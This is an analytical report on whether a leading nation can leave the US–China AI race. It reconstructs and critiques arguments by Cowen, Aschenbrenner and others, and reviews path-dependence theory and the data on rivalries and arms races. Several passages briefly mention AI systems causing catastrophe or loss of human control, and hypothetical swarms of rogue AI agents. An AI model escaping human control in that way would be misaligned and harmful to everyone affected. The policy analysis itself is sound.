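# Great-power rivalry over AI and whether a leading nation can leave it

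## The argument for staying in the competition

Great-power rivalry over artificial intelligence is the contest between states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable AI systems and turn them into economic and military strength. A great power is a state strong enough to fight any other on roughly equal terms and to shape events beyond its own region. Two such states are rivals when they see each other as threatening competitors over many years and expect further conflict. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, and then superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Some of the people who build these systems fear an AI catastrophe, in which AI systems themselves, rather than a war between states, cause mass death or a permanent loss of human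 control.

The United States holds about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier, in the view of the blogger Alberto (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). But in July 2026 a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI topped a popular coding benchmark, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*.

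Several writers hold that the country in front cannot simply stop, however dangerous the technology. Put together from their work and made as strong as it will go, the case has four premises:

1. Rivalry between leading states follows tracks that earlier events laid (political scientists speak of path dependence). A government inherits its rival and its fears, and cannot choose to be in no contest at all.
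2. Contenders differ in how benign they are, that is, in how safe, free and prosperous they leave other people and states. So it matters to those others who leads.
3. A leading state that stops alone hands the lead to its rival, and a working agreement under which both stop is out of reach.
4. War between great powers, or domination by a rival, is a danger at least comparable with AI catastrophe.

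Therefore the more benign power should keep competing.

This is a reconstruction, and no single author asserts all of it. Suppose a surviving world led by the more benign power is worth 1, a surviving world led by the rival is worth *v*, and AI catastrophe is worth 0. If *c* is the chance of catastrophe when the leading state keeps competing and wins, and *d* is the chance when it stops and the rival carries on alone, then staying is worth 1 − *c* and stopping alone is worth (1 − *d*)*v*. With illustrative figures of 20 percent for *c* and 10 percent for *d*, stopping alone is better only if *v* is above about 0.89. Premise 2 implies that *v* is below 1, and premise 4 that it is far below 1.

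Mutual restraint, in which both sides slow down by treaty or tacit understanding, changes the calculation. If it held, kept the leading state ahead and cut the chance of catastrophe to *m*, it would be worth 1 − *m*, which is better than staying in the race whenever *m* is smaller than *c*. This comparison does not depend on how benign the rival is. The argument for staying in the race therefore depends heavily on the second half of premise 3, the claim that no agreement can be reached.

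### Anarchy and the security dilemma

States deal with one another under what scholars of international relations call anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them to enforce their promises or come to their rescue, so each has to see to its own safety. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described the dilemma that results, in which what one state does to protect itself makes another less safe, so both arm. He thought the dilemma was most severe where attack is easier than defence and where outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

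Britain before the First World War depended on imported food and wanted a navy that nobody could beat, but that navy could also blockade German ports. Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its fleet, Britain unveiled the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and each side kept building in response to the other. Prasad and Welch, who retell this history in *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, write that Germany wanted to displace Britain as Europe's leading power, so fear alone did not drive this arms race.

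AI looks like a bad case by Jervis's standards, at least in computer security. An owner can use the same system to find and fix holes in its own software and to find holes in a rival's. And premise 2 will not reassure the rival. Alberto reports that when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony. An official in Beijing can make the same four-premise argument with China and the United States switched.

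### Cowen's version

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) made much of the case in a short essay that March, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that most living Americans have always had American hegemony, meaning that their country was strong enough to set the main rules for other states, and the physical safety that came with it. They had also never lived through truly radical technological change. He argued that AI was about to bring such change, and that the fate of Ukraine and Taiwan might end American hegemony.

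Cowen's main conclusion from this was that no "ongoing stasis" is possible. People who ask whether to go ahead with AI are comparing it with a calm that is ending anyway, and he thought they should instead ask whether they will get something in return for the upheaval. He expected AI to bring cheaper and more widely available intelligence, help against other existential risks, and the promise of extending American hegemony "just a bit more". Waiting would mean a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. He did not think international cooperation was a realistic option, given that governments could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

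Cowen states premise 3 outright. He takes premise 2 for granted and gives no reason why people outside the United States should prefer its lead. He gives only a loose form of premise 1, that history has started moving again and nobody can opt out, which is weaker than saying that past events fixed the present rivalry. On premise 4, he offers "radical agnosticism", the view that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of such a technology and that every specific scenario, including AI catastrophe, is pretty unlikely. He never compares the two dangers in that premise.

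Cowen's agnosticism about AI catastrophe conflicts with the rest of his argument. He also forecasts that rivals will not cooperate and that a Chinese lead would turn out worse. If nobody can see far enough ahead to worry about catastrophe, it is hard to see how he can be confident in these forecasts. His evidence on cooperation is also weaker than it looks, because a trade body with many members and an ongoing war are poor comparisons for a narrow agreement between two governments. The Korea Times notes that Washington and Beijing reached such an agreement in November 2024, when they agreed that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be delegated to AI. Neither lost ground in the race by agreeing to this, so the example refutes only the strongest version of his claim that rivals will not cooperate.

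Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, answered Cowen's essay passage by passage. He agreed that stasis was over and that nobody was going to prevent the next generation of models. But he argued that being uncertain about a danger doesn't reduce it. He gave the example of a traveller who is radically uncertain whether a plane can land safely, and who therefore should not board it. If everyone must board some plane eventually, he argued, that is a reason to work on air safety first. He also rejected the claim that catastrophe requires a long chain of unlikely events. He considered it the natural result of building something faster and more intelligent than people and giving it goals.

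Premise 3 can justify taking a risk, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is. Mowshowitz showed this with a hypothetical about China, and the point holds whatever one thinks of the rest of his reply. Suppose, he wrote, that building AGI quickly in America has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and leaving it to China has a 75 percent chance. (He did not endorse the numbers.) America should perhaps then go ahead, with a heavy heart, but the chance of killing everyone would still be 50 percent. He added that treating the race as settled makes it faster and less safe, and he doubted that China could make real progress on its own rather than by imitating American work. That doubt looks weaker now that Chinese models have come much closer to the leading ones. Cowen complained that replies like this one did not address the China argument, but Mowshowitz did address it, if briefly.

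### Aschenbrenner's version

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, also from 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner accepted the need to compete but objected to plunging ahead. He wrote that AGI will in effect be the most powerful weapon ever made. He argued that the United States must therefore beat China, because whoever dominates in AI may be able to dominate the world, but that it must also have reliable command and control over the weapon, for which nobody had a convincing technical plan. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 percent over twenty years, a risk low enough that he called himself optimistic, but still frightening. He proposed a very large private effort on alignment, together with independent auditors. If the auditors found that a model was capable of catastrophic damage and it failed its safety checks, the company would hold it back until it had done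 the necessary work.

The following year he expanded this into *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he self-published in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). He supports premises 2 and 4 by arguing that the military advantage would be very large. Superintelligent systems doing weapons research could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might equal the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition's technology was perhaps twenty to thirty years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thought a lead in superintelligence would probably be enough to destroy even a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others is called a decisive strategic advantage.

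The Gulf War comparison supports less than Aschenbrenner claims. The coalition already had weapons and crews trained to use them, whereas a lead in AI research becomes a comparable military advantage only after factories have turned designs into equipment. He expects robots to speed up that process but admits that many frictions could slow it down.

His treatment of agreements is more careful than Cowen's. He asks whether a cheat could break out of a treaty and overtake everyone else. In the 1980s the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals substantially but still kept thousands of warheads each, so a cheat would have gained very little from a secret crash programme. Where the permitted level is close to zero, or the technology is changing fast, the same programme might give the cheat a decisive lead. He thinks the second problem is acute for AI, which is why he calls a safety treaty "fanciful".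 His reasoning is sound if a lead of months is decisive, but weaker if it isn't, because a cheat would then gain less.

Aschenbrenner values a lead partly because it allows time for caution. A two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a dangerous moment to check that its systems were under control, whereas with a two-month lead it would keep racing. Once the United States had plainly won, he thinks it should offer China a deal: non-interference in Chinese affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in exchange for rules on safety and against the spread of the technology. Situational Awareness therefore offers a way out of the rivalry, but only after victory. Aschenbrenner also expects the race itself to create tremendous incentives for a first strike, since whoever is behind will want to wreck the leader's computing clusters while there is still time. This complicates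 premise 4, because the danger of war then counts against competing as well as for it.

Prasad and Welch reach the same conclusion from a different picture of the race. They think it has no finish line, any lead can be reversed, and what matters is being ahead at every moment. If China caught up and its leader, Xi Jinping, did not expect the parity to last, he might think he had to attack Taiwan soon or lose the chance. They borrow the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for this pressure. But one of the cases they cite is Japan, a weaker state that attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected their dependence on America to grow. By the same logic, a widening American lead could provoke the war that Prasad and Welch want that lead to deter. They would also keep competing only as long as concerns about existential safety do not become overwhelming, a condition that people tend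 to omit when they repeat the argument.

### The argument in politics, and whether its authors have moved

A shorter version of this argument is common in Washington. Lawfare quotes senators from both parties, Ted Cruz, who in May 2025 wanted to beat China by out-innovating it rather than by regulating, and Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. President Trump insists that the United States must not lose the race, according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the belief that the first state to reach AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, but describes it as the dominant narrative in Washington's AI policy circles. None of these statements includes Aschenbrenner's other demand, reliable control.

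The opposing view has gained ground too. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a report calling for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China over perhaps a decade. Even Amodei, who wants democracies to stay ahead, wrote in September that companies must improve their models more slowly (quoted in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

Cowen's view has changed little. Asked in the summer of 2026 what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much" in The Free Press, citing the logic of the technology itself. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that in September Cowen was challenging people who worry about AI risk to turn their fears into predictions an investor could use.

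Aschenbrenner changed his mind about who should act. In 2023 he was glad not to have to rely on government, but by 2024 he was telling AI companies that they had a duty to work with the military and the intelligence services. As far as is known, he has not retracted his view on China. NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa* reports that a later letter to his hedge fund's investors forecasts superintelligence by 2028 "barring a regulatory ban" and describes hypothetical swarms of rogue AI agents. He also has a financial interest in AI. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that his fund bet heavily on the AI build-out and that he kept a stake in Anthropic after the fund collapsed in July 2026. That interest is a reason to check his premises, though they could still be true.

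These authors argue least for premise 1, about tracks. This report discusses it first, in "What path dependence means" and "The evidence that rivalries follow established tracks". The next two sections test premise 2 by examining what makes a great power benign and whether it matters which country leads in AI. The history and theory relevant to premise 3 are in "Why a state may be unable to stop alone", "How great-power rivalries have ended" and "Agreements to limit one technology". Premise 4 requires comparing the risk of war to the risk of AI catastrophe, and the risk of war with the AI competition to the risk without it. Each comparison has its own section before the conclusion.

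## What path dependence means

According to Premise 1 of the argument for staying in the competition, earlier events set the course that rivals now follow. Social scientists define this idea fairly precisely. A process is path-dependent when early events change which later outcomes are likely, because each step makes the next step in the same direction easier or cheaper. It reaches lock-in once leaving the path would mean giving up more than any actor will accept.

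### The keyboard

The idea became well known through *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985), in which the economic historian Paul David asked why keyboards still have a layout that nothing in a computer requires. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867 and spent six years rearranging the keys so that the type bars would jam less often. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 of these machines in the United States, and inventors had already found ways to build a typewriter that didn't jam. When touch typing arrived, its teachers used the Remington layout from the beginning. Offices bought machines with the layout most typists knew, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily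 relearn the keyboard, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

The economist Brian Arthur supplied the general model. In Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, half the buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, they arrive in random order, and every sale improves a technology for the next buyer. Suppose someone who prefers A initially values it at 10 and B at 8, and each sale of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once B is more than 20 sales ahead, even the people who prefer A buy B, and A never sells again. Random arrivals will sooner or later give one technology such a lead. Nobody can predict which one, the winner may be the worse technology, and a small subsidy that would have changed the outcome early on has no effect later. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and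 Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that buyers' expectations about one another can strengthen the lock-in.

### The urn

The simplest mathematical model of path dependence is the Pólya urn. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it together with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. In a model of rivalry between two states, a red draw stands for a hostile act and a black draw for a conciliatory one.

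The probability of drawing three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, compared with 1/8 for three heads from a fair coin. The urn then holds four red balls and one black, so the next draw is red with probability 4/5, while the coin's chance of heads is still 1/2.

According to the standard theorem in Pemantle (2007), *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the share of red balls in this urn settles at a random value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first three draws are red, the urn has a 15/16 chance of ending up mostly red. Black balls still keep turning up for ever, so the urn never locks in to one colour.

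One colour can stop being drawn altogether only if reinforcement is stronger. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. The first three draws are now all red with probability 0.36. If they are, the next draw is red with probability 16/17, and there is about a 76 percent chance that black is never drawn again. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (van der Hofstad, Holmes and colleagues, 2014) gives the general condition. If a colour with *n* balls has weight *W*(*n*), every draw after some point is the same colour whenever the sum 1/*W*(1) + 1/*W*(2) + 1/*W*(3) + … is finite. The sum is finite for squares and infinite for the ordinary urn. With much weaker reinforcement, such as square roots, the two colours end up with equal shares regardless of the early draws.

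Even a slight push in the other direction changes the long run. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour, Pemantle explains, the shares always converge to one half, but very slowly. Halving the expected imbalance takes roughly 10^150 times as many draws, so for any government's purposes, the early draws determine the outcome. In *Path Dependence* (2006), the political scientist Scott Page similarly distinguished processes in which history affects what happens next from those in which it affects where they finally settle.

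People who describe the United States and China as locked into a race seem to have the urn with squares in mind. But path dependence is equally compatible with the ordinary urn, in which a bad start makes hostility more common but still leaves room for spells of cooperation. The data in "The evidence that rivalries follow established tracks" bear on which urn real rivalries resemble.

### What could reinforce a rivalry

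Political scientists often use "path dependence" loosely, to mean only that the past matters. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, restricted it to processes in which each step along a path makes it harder to leave. He took four sources of such processes from Arthur's work on technology: high set-up costs, learning by doing, gains from doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations. He argued that all four are common in politics, and that mistakes take longer to correct in politics than in a market because results are hard to measure and people who create institutions deliberately make them hard to undo.

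Pierson wrote mainly about parties, laws and welfare states. Carried over to two hostile great powers, his reasoning suggests several mechanisms:

- Arms industries and armed services: a government that has already paid for shipyards, laboratories and trained officers gets its next weapon more cheaply, and the people who work there lobby for it.
- Alliances: allies build their own forces and bases around the rivalry, and they may treat a settlement as a betrayal.
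- Hostile beliefs: officials who must interpret a murky situation tend to accept what confirms their picture and discount the rest, so they read a concession as a trick.
- Domestic politics: a leader who backs down pays for it at the next election, while the benefits come later and go to someone else.
- Unresolved territory: a disputed island or border provides repeated occasions for a crisis, and each crisis makes giving way more humiliating.

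Territorial disputes may not be path dependent. If two states quarrel over an island for a century simply because both want it, the dispute has persisted because its original cause has. It is path dependent only if earlier crises have made it harder to concede, so that the two governments would quarrel less if they met the same dispute today without that history.

The theory is also difficult to extend from domestic politics to relations between states. Pierson relied on competition being weak in politics, where no rival institution is ready to replace a bad one, but he allowed that models of competition might fit international relations. A state that wastes its wealth on a pointless rivalry may lose ground to others and have to abandon the rivalry. But a state that relaxes first can also lose ground, so it's unclear whether competition would push states to leave a rivalry or stay in it.

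The political sociologist James Mahoney set a stricter test in 2000. As quoted in Understanding Society's *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), he required the starting event to be contingent, meaning that earlier conditions cannot explain it, and later events to follow from it almost deterministically. He used the term critical juncture for a short period in which several paths are open and the choice between them has lasting effects. He also described chains in which each event provokes a reaction, as when one navy's new battleship leads another to order two. Such a chain can last for decades without making the next step easier, in which case it is not path-dependent in Pierson's sense. Much of what looks like a fixed path in an arms race may be a chain of this kind, which could stop when either side stops provoking the other.

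### Whether states could pay to leave a bad path

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think people make far too much of lock-in. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), they separated three claims. An early choice may last without being any worse than the alternatives. It may turn out to be worse in a way nobody could have foreseen. Or people may know that a better path is available and worth the switch, and still stay where they are. They regarded only the last as a real failure, and thought it rare because anyone who sees the better option can profit from supplying it. The owner of a better keyboard, for example, can patent it, borrow against future sales and pay for typists to retrain.

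The QWERTY story is weak evidence against them. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. He suggested that private firms did not bother because a retrained typist could take the skill to another employer. But with a ten-day payback, firms would have gained from retraining even with high staff turnover, which makes the Navy figure look too good to be true. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested the general claim in laboratory markets in 2009 and found no case of participants getting stuck with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). However, Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability calculations and found strong support for the view that specific historical circumstances shaped the layout. QWERTY is therefore a good example of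 path dependence but a poor example of harmful lock-in, since it remains unclear whether a better keyboard lost.

The objection is much weaker when applied to states. Pierson replied that private investors cannot use patents or venture capital to profit from building an economy's key institutions, and that the mechanisms that reward far-sighted choices in markets are almost certainly much weaker in politics. They are weaker still between two armed rivals, because no bank will lend against a peace that may arrive in thirty years, and no court will act against a state that is paid to disarm but keeps its weapons. A government can order everyone in its country to switch together, as Britain's did when it adopted the metric system (one of Pierson's examples), but nobody can give that order to the United States and China. States do sometimes buy things from each other, as the United States did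 when it bought Alaska from Russia in 1867. But Russia had to hand over Alaska only once, while a rival paid for restraint would have to keep exercising it every year.

Whether leaving is worthwhile also depends on how far ahead leaders look. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an online notebook, says that for switching to make sense, the discounted value of the gain must exceed the loss from switching. Suppose that a country loses 150 now by leaving a rivalry and gains 10 a year from then on. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the gain is worth 200, so the country should leave. A leader who counts only the next four years sees a gain of about 35 and stays. Lock-in need not be permanent, because the expected gain can change. If both governments came to believe that racing had a substantial chance of ending in AI catastrophe, the yearly gain from a joint exit would rise and might then be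 enough to outweigh the loss.

### History or structure

Path dependence is close to the opposite of inevitability. Several outcomes are possible before the critical juncture, and afterwards leaving the path taken is difficult but not impossible. Anyone who claims that rivalry between the leading powers was bound to happen is relying on another theory, usually structural realism.

Kenneth Waltz set out structural realism in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that anarchy among states that want to survive keeps producing balances of power, whatever kinds of government those states have. John Mearsheimer gave a harsher version in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argued that great powers can always hurt one another and can never be sure of one another's intentions, so the safest course for each is to become as strong as possible and ideally to dominate its own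 region. He predicted that China would try to dominate Asia if it kept growing richer, and that the United States would resist. The two countries' past plays almost no part in his argument.

Premise 1 combines the two theories. It makes a historical claim, that a government inherits its rival and its fears, and a structural one, that it cannot choose to be in no contest at all. If the American and Chinese governments woke up tomorrow with their power unchanged but no memory of each other, Mearsheimer would expect them to become rivals again before long. They might not if their hostility rests on accumulated beliefs, alliances and arms industries.

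The theories also imply different ways out of the rivalry. If structure drives it, it ends when an authority arises above the states or when one of them stops being a great power, and a cautious government can't arrange either in time. If history drives it, governments should act at a juncture, before changing course becomes harder, or later dismantle the mechanisms that sustain the rivalry one by one. Path dependence is therefore a reason to seek an agreement quickly, and only the structural theory supports settling in for a permanent contest. But Waltz said that his theory explained broad patterns and did not predict particular foreign policies, so two states bound to compete in general could still be free to leave one technology out of the competition.

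### A hard case: 1945 to 1947

Both theories could explain the start of the Cold War. In the spring of 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union were allies about to defeat Germany. By the autumn of 1947, each was organising half of Europe against the other.

Structural realism explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union became rivals after 1945. Germany and Japan were in ruins, Britain was close to bankruptcy, and only two states could still seriously threaten each other. If habit were decisive, almost four years of cooperation against Hitler should have led to more cooperation, but they counted for very little. A defender of path dependence can answer that an older pattern of hostility resurfaced, since American troops had landed in Russia in 1918 and Washington had refused to recognise the Soviet government until 1933. But if defenders can choose whichever part of the past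 fits the outcome, the theory can never be shown to be wrong.

The timing and form of the Cold War rivalry are harder to explain by structure alone. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in mid-1947, and its military spending from about $83 billion in 1945 to about $9 billion in 1948. A state that saw decades of rivalry as unavoidable probably would not have disarmed this much, although the US monopoly on the atomic bomb made doing so less risky. Stalin also backed down under pressure when he withdrew his troops from northern Iran in May 1946.

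Chance also played a part. In July 1944 the Democratic Party replaced Vice President Henry Wallace with Harry Truman on its ticket, and Franklin Roosevelt died 82 days into the new term. Wallace wanted an accommodation with Moscow, and Truman dismissed him from the cabinet in September 1946 after he argued for one in public. A President Wallace might never have announced the Truman Doctrine of March 1947, which promised support to countries resisting communist pressure. His replacement in 1944 therefore comes close to what Mahoney calls a contingent event. But Wallace could not have removed the Red Army from Poland. The historian John Lewis Gaddis concluded in *We Now Know* (1997) that a cold war was unavoidable as long as Stalin ran the Soviet Union. That explanation relies more on Stalin and his system than on anarchy or path dependence.

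Some of the reinforcing mechanisms were already at work. In February 1946 the American diplomat George Kennan cabled from Moscow that Soviet leaders needed a hostile outside world to justify their dictatorship. That September the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Nikolai Novikov, reported that the United States was seeking world supremacy. Each government now had an official account of the other that it could use to interpret later events. When the United States offered Europe the Marshall Plan in June 1947, Stalin treated it as an attack on his sphere of influence and forbade the East European governments to take part.

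The most plausible reading is that structure and Stalin together made some rivalry very likely by 1945, but its scale was not settled for several more years. The expensive commitments came later, with the NATO alliance in 1949 and the Korean War in 1950. American military spending reached about $53 billion in 1953 and never fell below $40 billion after the Korean armistice. Structure can explain part of this spending, since the United States still faced the Soviet Union, which now had the bomb. But it had also faced the Soviet Union in 1948, when it was spending $9 billion and both sides could have limited the contest far more cheaply.

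## The evidence that rivalries follow established tracks

The start of the Cold War fits both theories, and more study of that one case is unlikely to show which is right. Political scientists have therefore gathered data on hundreds of pairs of states. Much of this work uses records from the Correlates of War project, which list "militarised disputes" since 1816, cases where one government openly threatened, displayed or used force against another.

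### Pairs of states that keep clashing

In *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz counted two states as enduring rivals if they had at least six of these disputes over at least 20 years. They found 63 enduring rivalries between 1816 and 1992. These were about one in twenty of the pairs of states that had any dispute, but they accounted for nearly half of the wars.

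Some of that concentration follows from defining rivals by how many disputes they have. If every dispute had the same 10 percent chance of becoming a war, a pair of states with six disputes would have a 47 percent chance of fighting at least once, compared with 10 percent for a pair with one. To show that rivalry itself is dangerous, researchers have to compare how often individual disputes become wars, as the studies of arms races discussed below do.

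Diehl and Goertz based their model of how rivalries develop on the biological theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. They argued that a rivalry likewise settles early at its own usual level of hostility and stays near it until something large disturbs it. In most of their cases, disputes did not become steadily more or less severe. They also found that a political shock, such as a world war, a civil war or a new state's independence, was close to a necessary condition for an enduring rivalry to begin or end. But they counted any shock in the previous ten years, and a large part of the past two centuries falls within ten years of such an event, so finding a shock before nearly every beginning is weaker evidence than it seems.

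The steady level of hostility resembles the ordinary Pólya urn. The urn with squares is a poorer match, because enduring rivalries do end.

William Thompson objected to identifying rivalries by counting disputes. Two governments can regard each other as enemies for years before either makes a threat, and a big state can clash repeatedly with a small one it hardly thinks about. In *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* (2007), Thompson, Michael Colaresi and Karen Rasler used diplomatic histories to identify the states that governments regarded as threatening competitors and enemies. They listed more than 170 strategic rivalries since 1816 and separated those over territory from those over influence and rank, though many pairs had both.

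By Thompson's count, strategic rivals fought on opposite sides in 58 of 75 wars since 1816, and in 21 of 23 since 1945. Thompson identifies rivals from historians' accounts, which avoids the circularity of defining them by their disputes. But historians write more about the mutual fears of two governments that later went to war than about the same fears in governments that didn't, so a researcher who relies on their books will tend to find rivalry wherever there was a war.

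### How the steps to war add up

Senese and Vasquez give a more detailed account in *The Steps to War* (2008), using data on disputes from 1816 to 2001. They start with territory, which they think people care about more than almost anything else that states dispute. In their path-dependent account, leaders handle a territorial claim by arming and finding allies, the other side does the same, both become more fearful, and each new crisis is more likely than the last to end in war. Miller (2025), a political scientist trained in this tradition, adds that these steps strengthen hardliners at home and close off peaceful ways out.

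Senese and Vasquez found that war became more likely as territorial disputes, outside alliances, repeated disputes and arms races combined. The pattern was clearest between 1816 and 1945. The evidence from the Cold War gave it only partial support. In that period, the chance of war fell again after a certain number of disputes, apparently because the two sides had learned ritual ways to confront each other without fighting. Colaresi and Thompson tested a similar combination of factors for 1919 to 1995 in *Alliances, Arms Buildups and Recurrent Conflict* (2005) and also found substantial support.

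Senese and Vasquez tested whether territory matters only because neighbours can fight each other and distant states mostly cannot. They estimated the effects of territorial claims and shared borders together. Sharing a border made a dispute more likely to arise but less likely to become a war. A territorial claim made war more likely, and the effect was larger for states without a common border.

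The political scientist Branislav Slantchev, who reviewed the book, was less convinced by the results on alliances and arms. One of the book's tests records whether a pair of states ever had each risk factor, so two states that fought, then armed, and then settled their next dispute peacefully would count the same as two that armed first and then fought. Slantchev also asked whether arming and seeking allies cause war or are what governments do when they already expect one. He found it odd, too, that diplomats could have followed self-defeating policies for nearly four centuries without noticing.

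These objections apply more strongly to the later steps than to the first. Governments can invent territorial claims as a pretext, as Slantchev notes, but many claims are decades older than the wars over them. Arms and alliances, by contrast, can change within a year or two of the fighting. The order of the steps is also doubtful. Rasler and Thompson found that contested territory and rivalry often began at the same time, so a simple sequence from one to the other is uncommon.

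### Arms races

Governments still quote the Roman maxim "If you want peace, prepare for war." Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tested it on 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending was growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, taking a high score to indicate an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only three of the other 71.

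Hardly anything else in the study of war predicts it that well, but critics soon argued that multiplying the rates does not reliably identify arms races. If one power's spending grows by 30 percent and the other's by 3 percent, the product is 90, about the same as when both grow by 9.5 percent, although only one side is arming quickly. Wallace also split each world war into many separate pairs of enemies. He therefore counted the Soviet Union's attack on Japan in August 1945 as a new case of an arms race leading to war, even though the Second World War had begun nearly six years earlier.

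Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the result on major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. He required both sides to have raised military spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years, and he avoided counting one large war many times. The relationship almost disappeared. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, used several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. She found a positive and significant link with all of them, and it held when she removed the pairs of disputing countries from the world wars. Miller has since applied the same test to newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, though he warns that his measure of mutual build-ups is unfinished.

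| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Apart from Wallace's, these results agree more than the researchers' dispute suggests. War was roughly two to three times as likely after an arms race as without one. Diehl reported no clear relationship because he had only 13 arms races, too few to tell a doubling of the risk from chance. But even after an arms race, nearly four in five disputes ended without war, and in Miller's data nine in ten wars had no mutual build-up before them.

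Whether the arming causes the wars is a separate question. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by calling for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, for example, a bitter dispute over a province led both governments to arm and to fight. It would be indirect if arming led to war by first producing alliances or bringing hardliners to power.

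Miller points out that the scholars who refuted Wallace did not show that arms races keep the peace. The data could not easily show this, because all four studies start from disputes or confrontations that have already happened. If a build-up frightens both sides into avoiding any dispute, the studies leave that success out. The figures are therefore good evidence that a dispute during an arms race is more dangerous than other disputes, but much weaker evidence on whether arming makes a country safer.

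### Rising powers and leading powers

Another body of research focuses on which states are growing rather than on the history of each pair. In *World Politics* (1958), A.F.K. Organski argued that peace is most secure when one satisfied power is far ahead of all others, and that war becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order catches up. This power transition theory contradicts the older idea that equal strength keeps the peace, and it is much closer to structural realism than to path dependence.

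Organski and Jacek Kugler tested power transition theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) on 20 contests between the strongest powers since 1860. Five of the ten contests in which one state was overtaking another ended in war, compared with none of the other ten. The difference is large, but the five wars included parts of the same world wars, so they were not independent events. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino reexamined the record in 2009 and concluded that transitions between leading powers are rare and more often result from wars than cause them.

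George Modelski and Thompson went further back, to 1494. In their theory of long cycles, set out in *Seapower in Global Politics* (1988), each global war produced a world power that controlled at least half of the world's naval strength. Its lead then wore away until the next global war. Portugal came first, followed by the Netherlands, Britain twice, and the United States. They dated the start of the five global wars to 1494, 1580, 1688, 1792 and 1914. These wars began 86 to 122 years apart, so another gap in that range would put the start of the next one between 2000 and 2036.

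Four gaps are very little to build a forecast on, and they depend on debatable choices. Portugal had a remarkable navy, but it is hard to call it the leading power of a world that contained the Ottoman Empire and Ming China. Modelski and Thompson also had to treat 1914 to 1945 as one war. Modelski later placed the next decisive phase between about 2026 and 2050 and thought that something other than war might settle it. These changes make the theory less alarming but harder to refute.

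The best-known argument that rivalries follow a pattern is the Thucydides Trap, named after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. The political scientist Graham Allison and a team at Harvard's Belfer Center listed 16 cases since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison argues that the United States and China are heading toward war, but that it is not inevitable.

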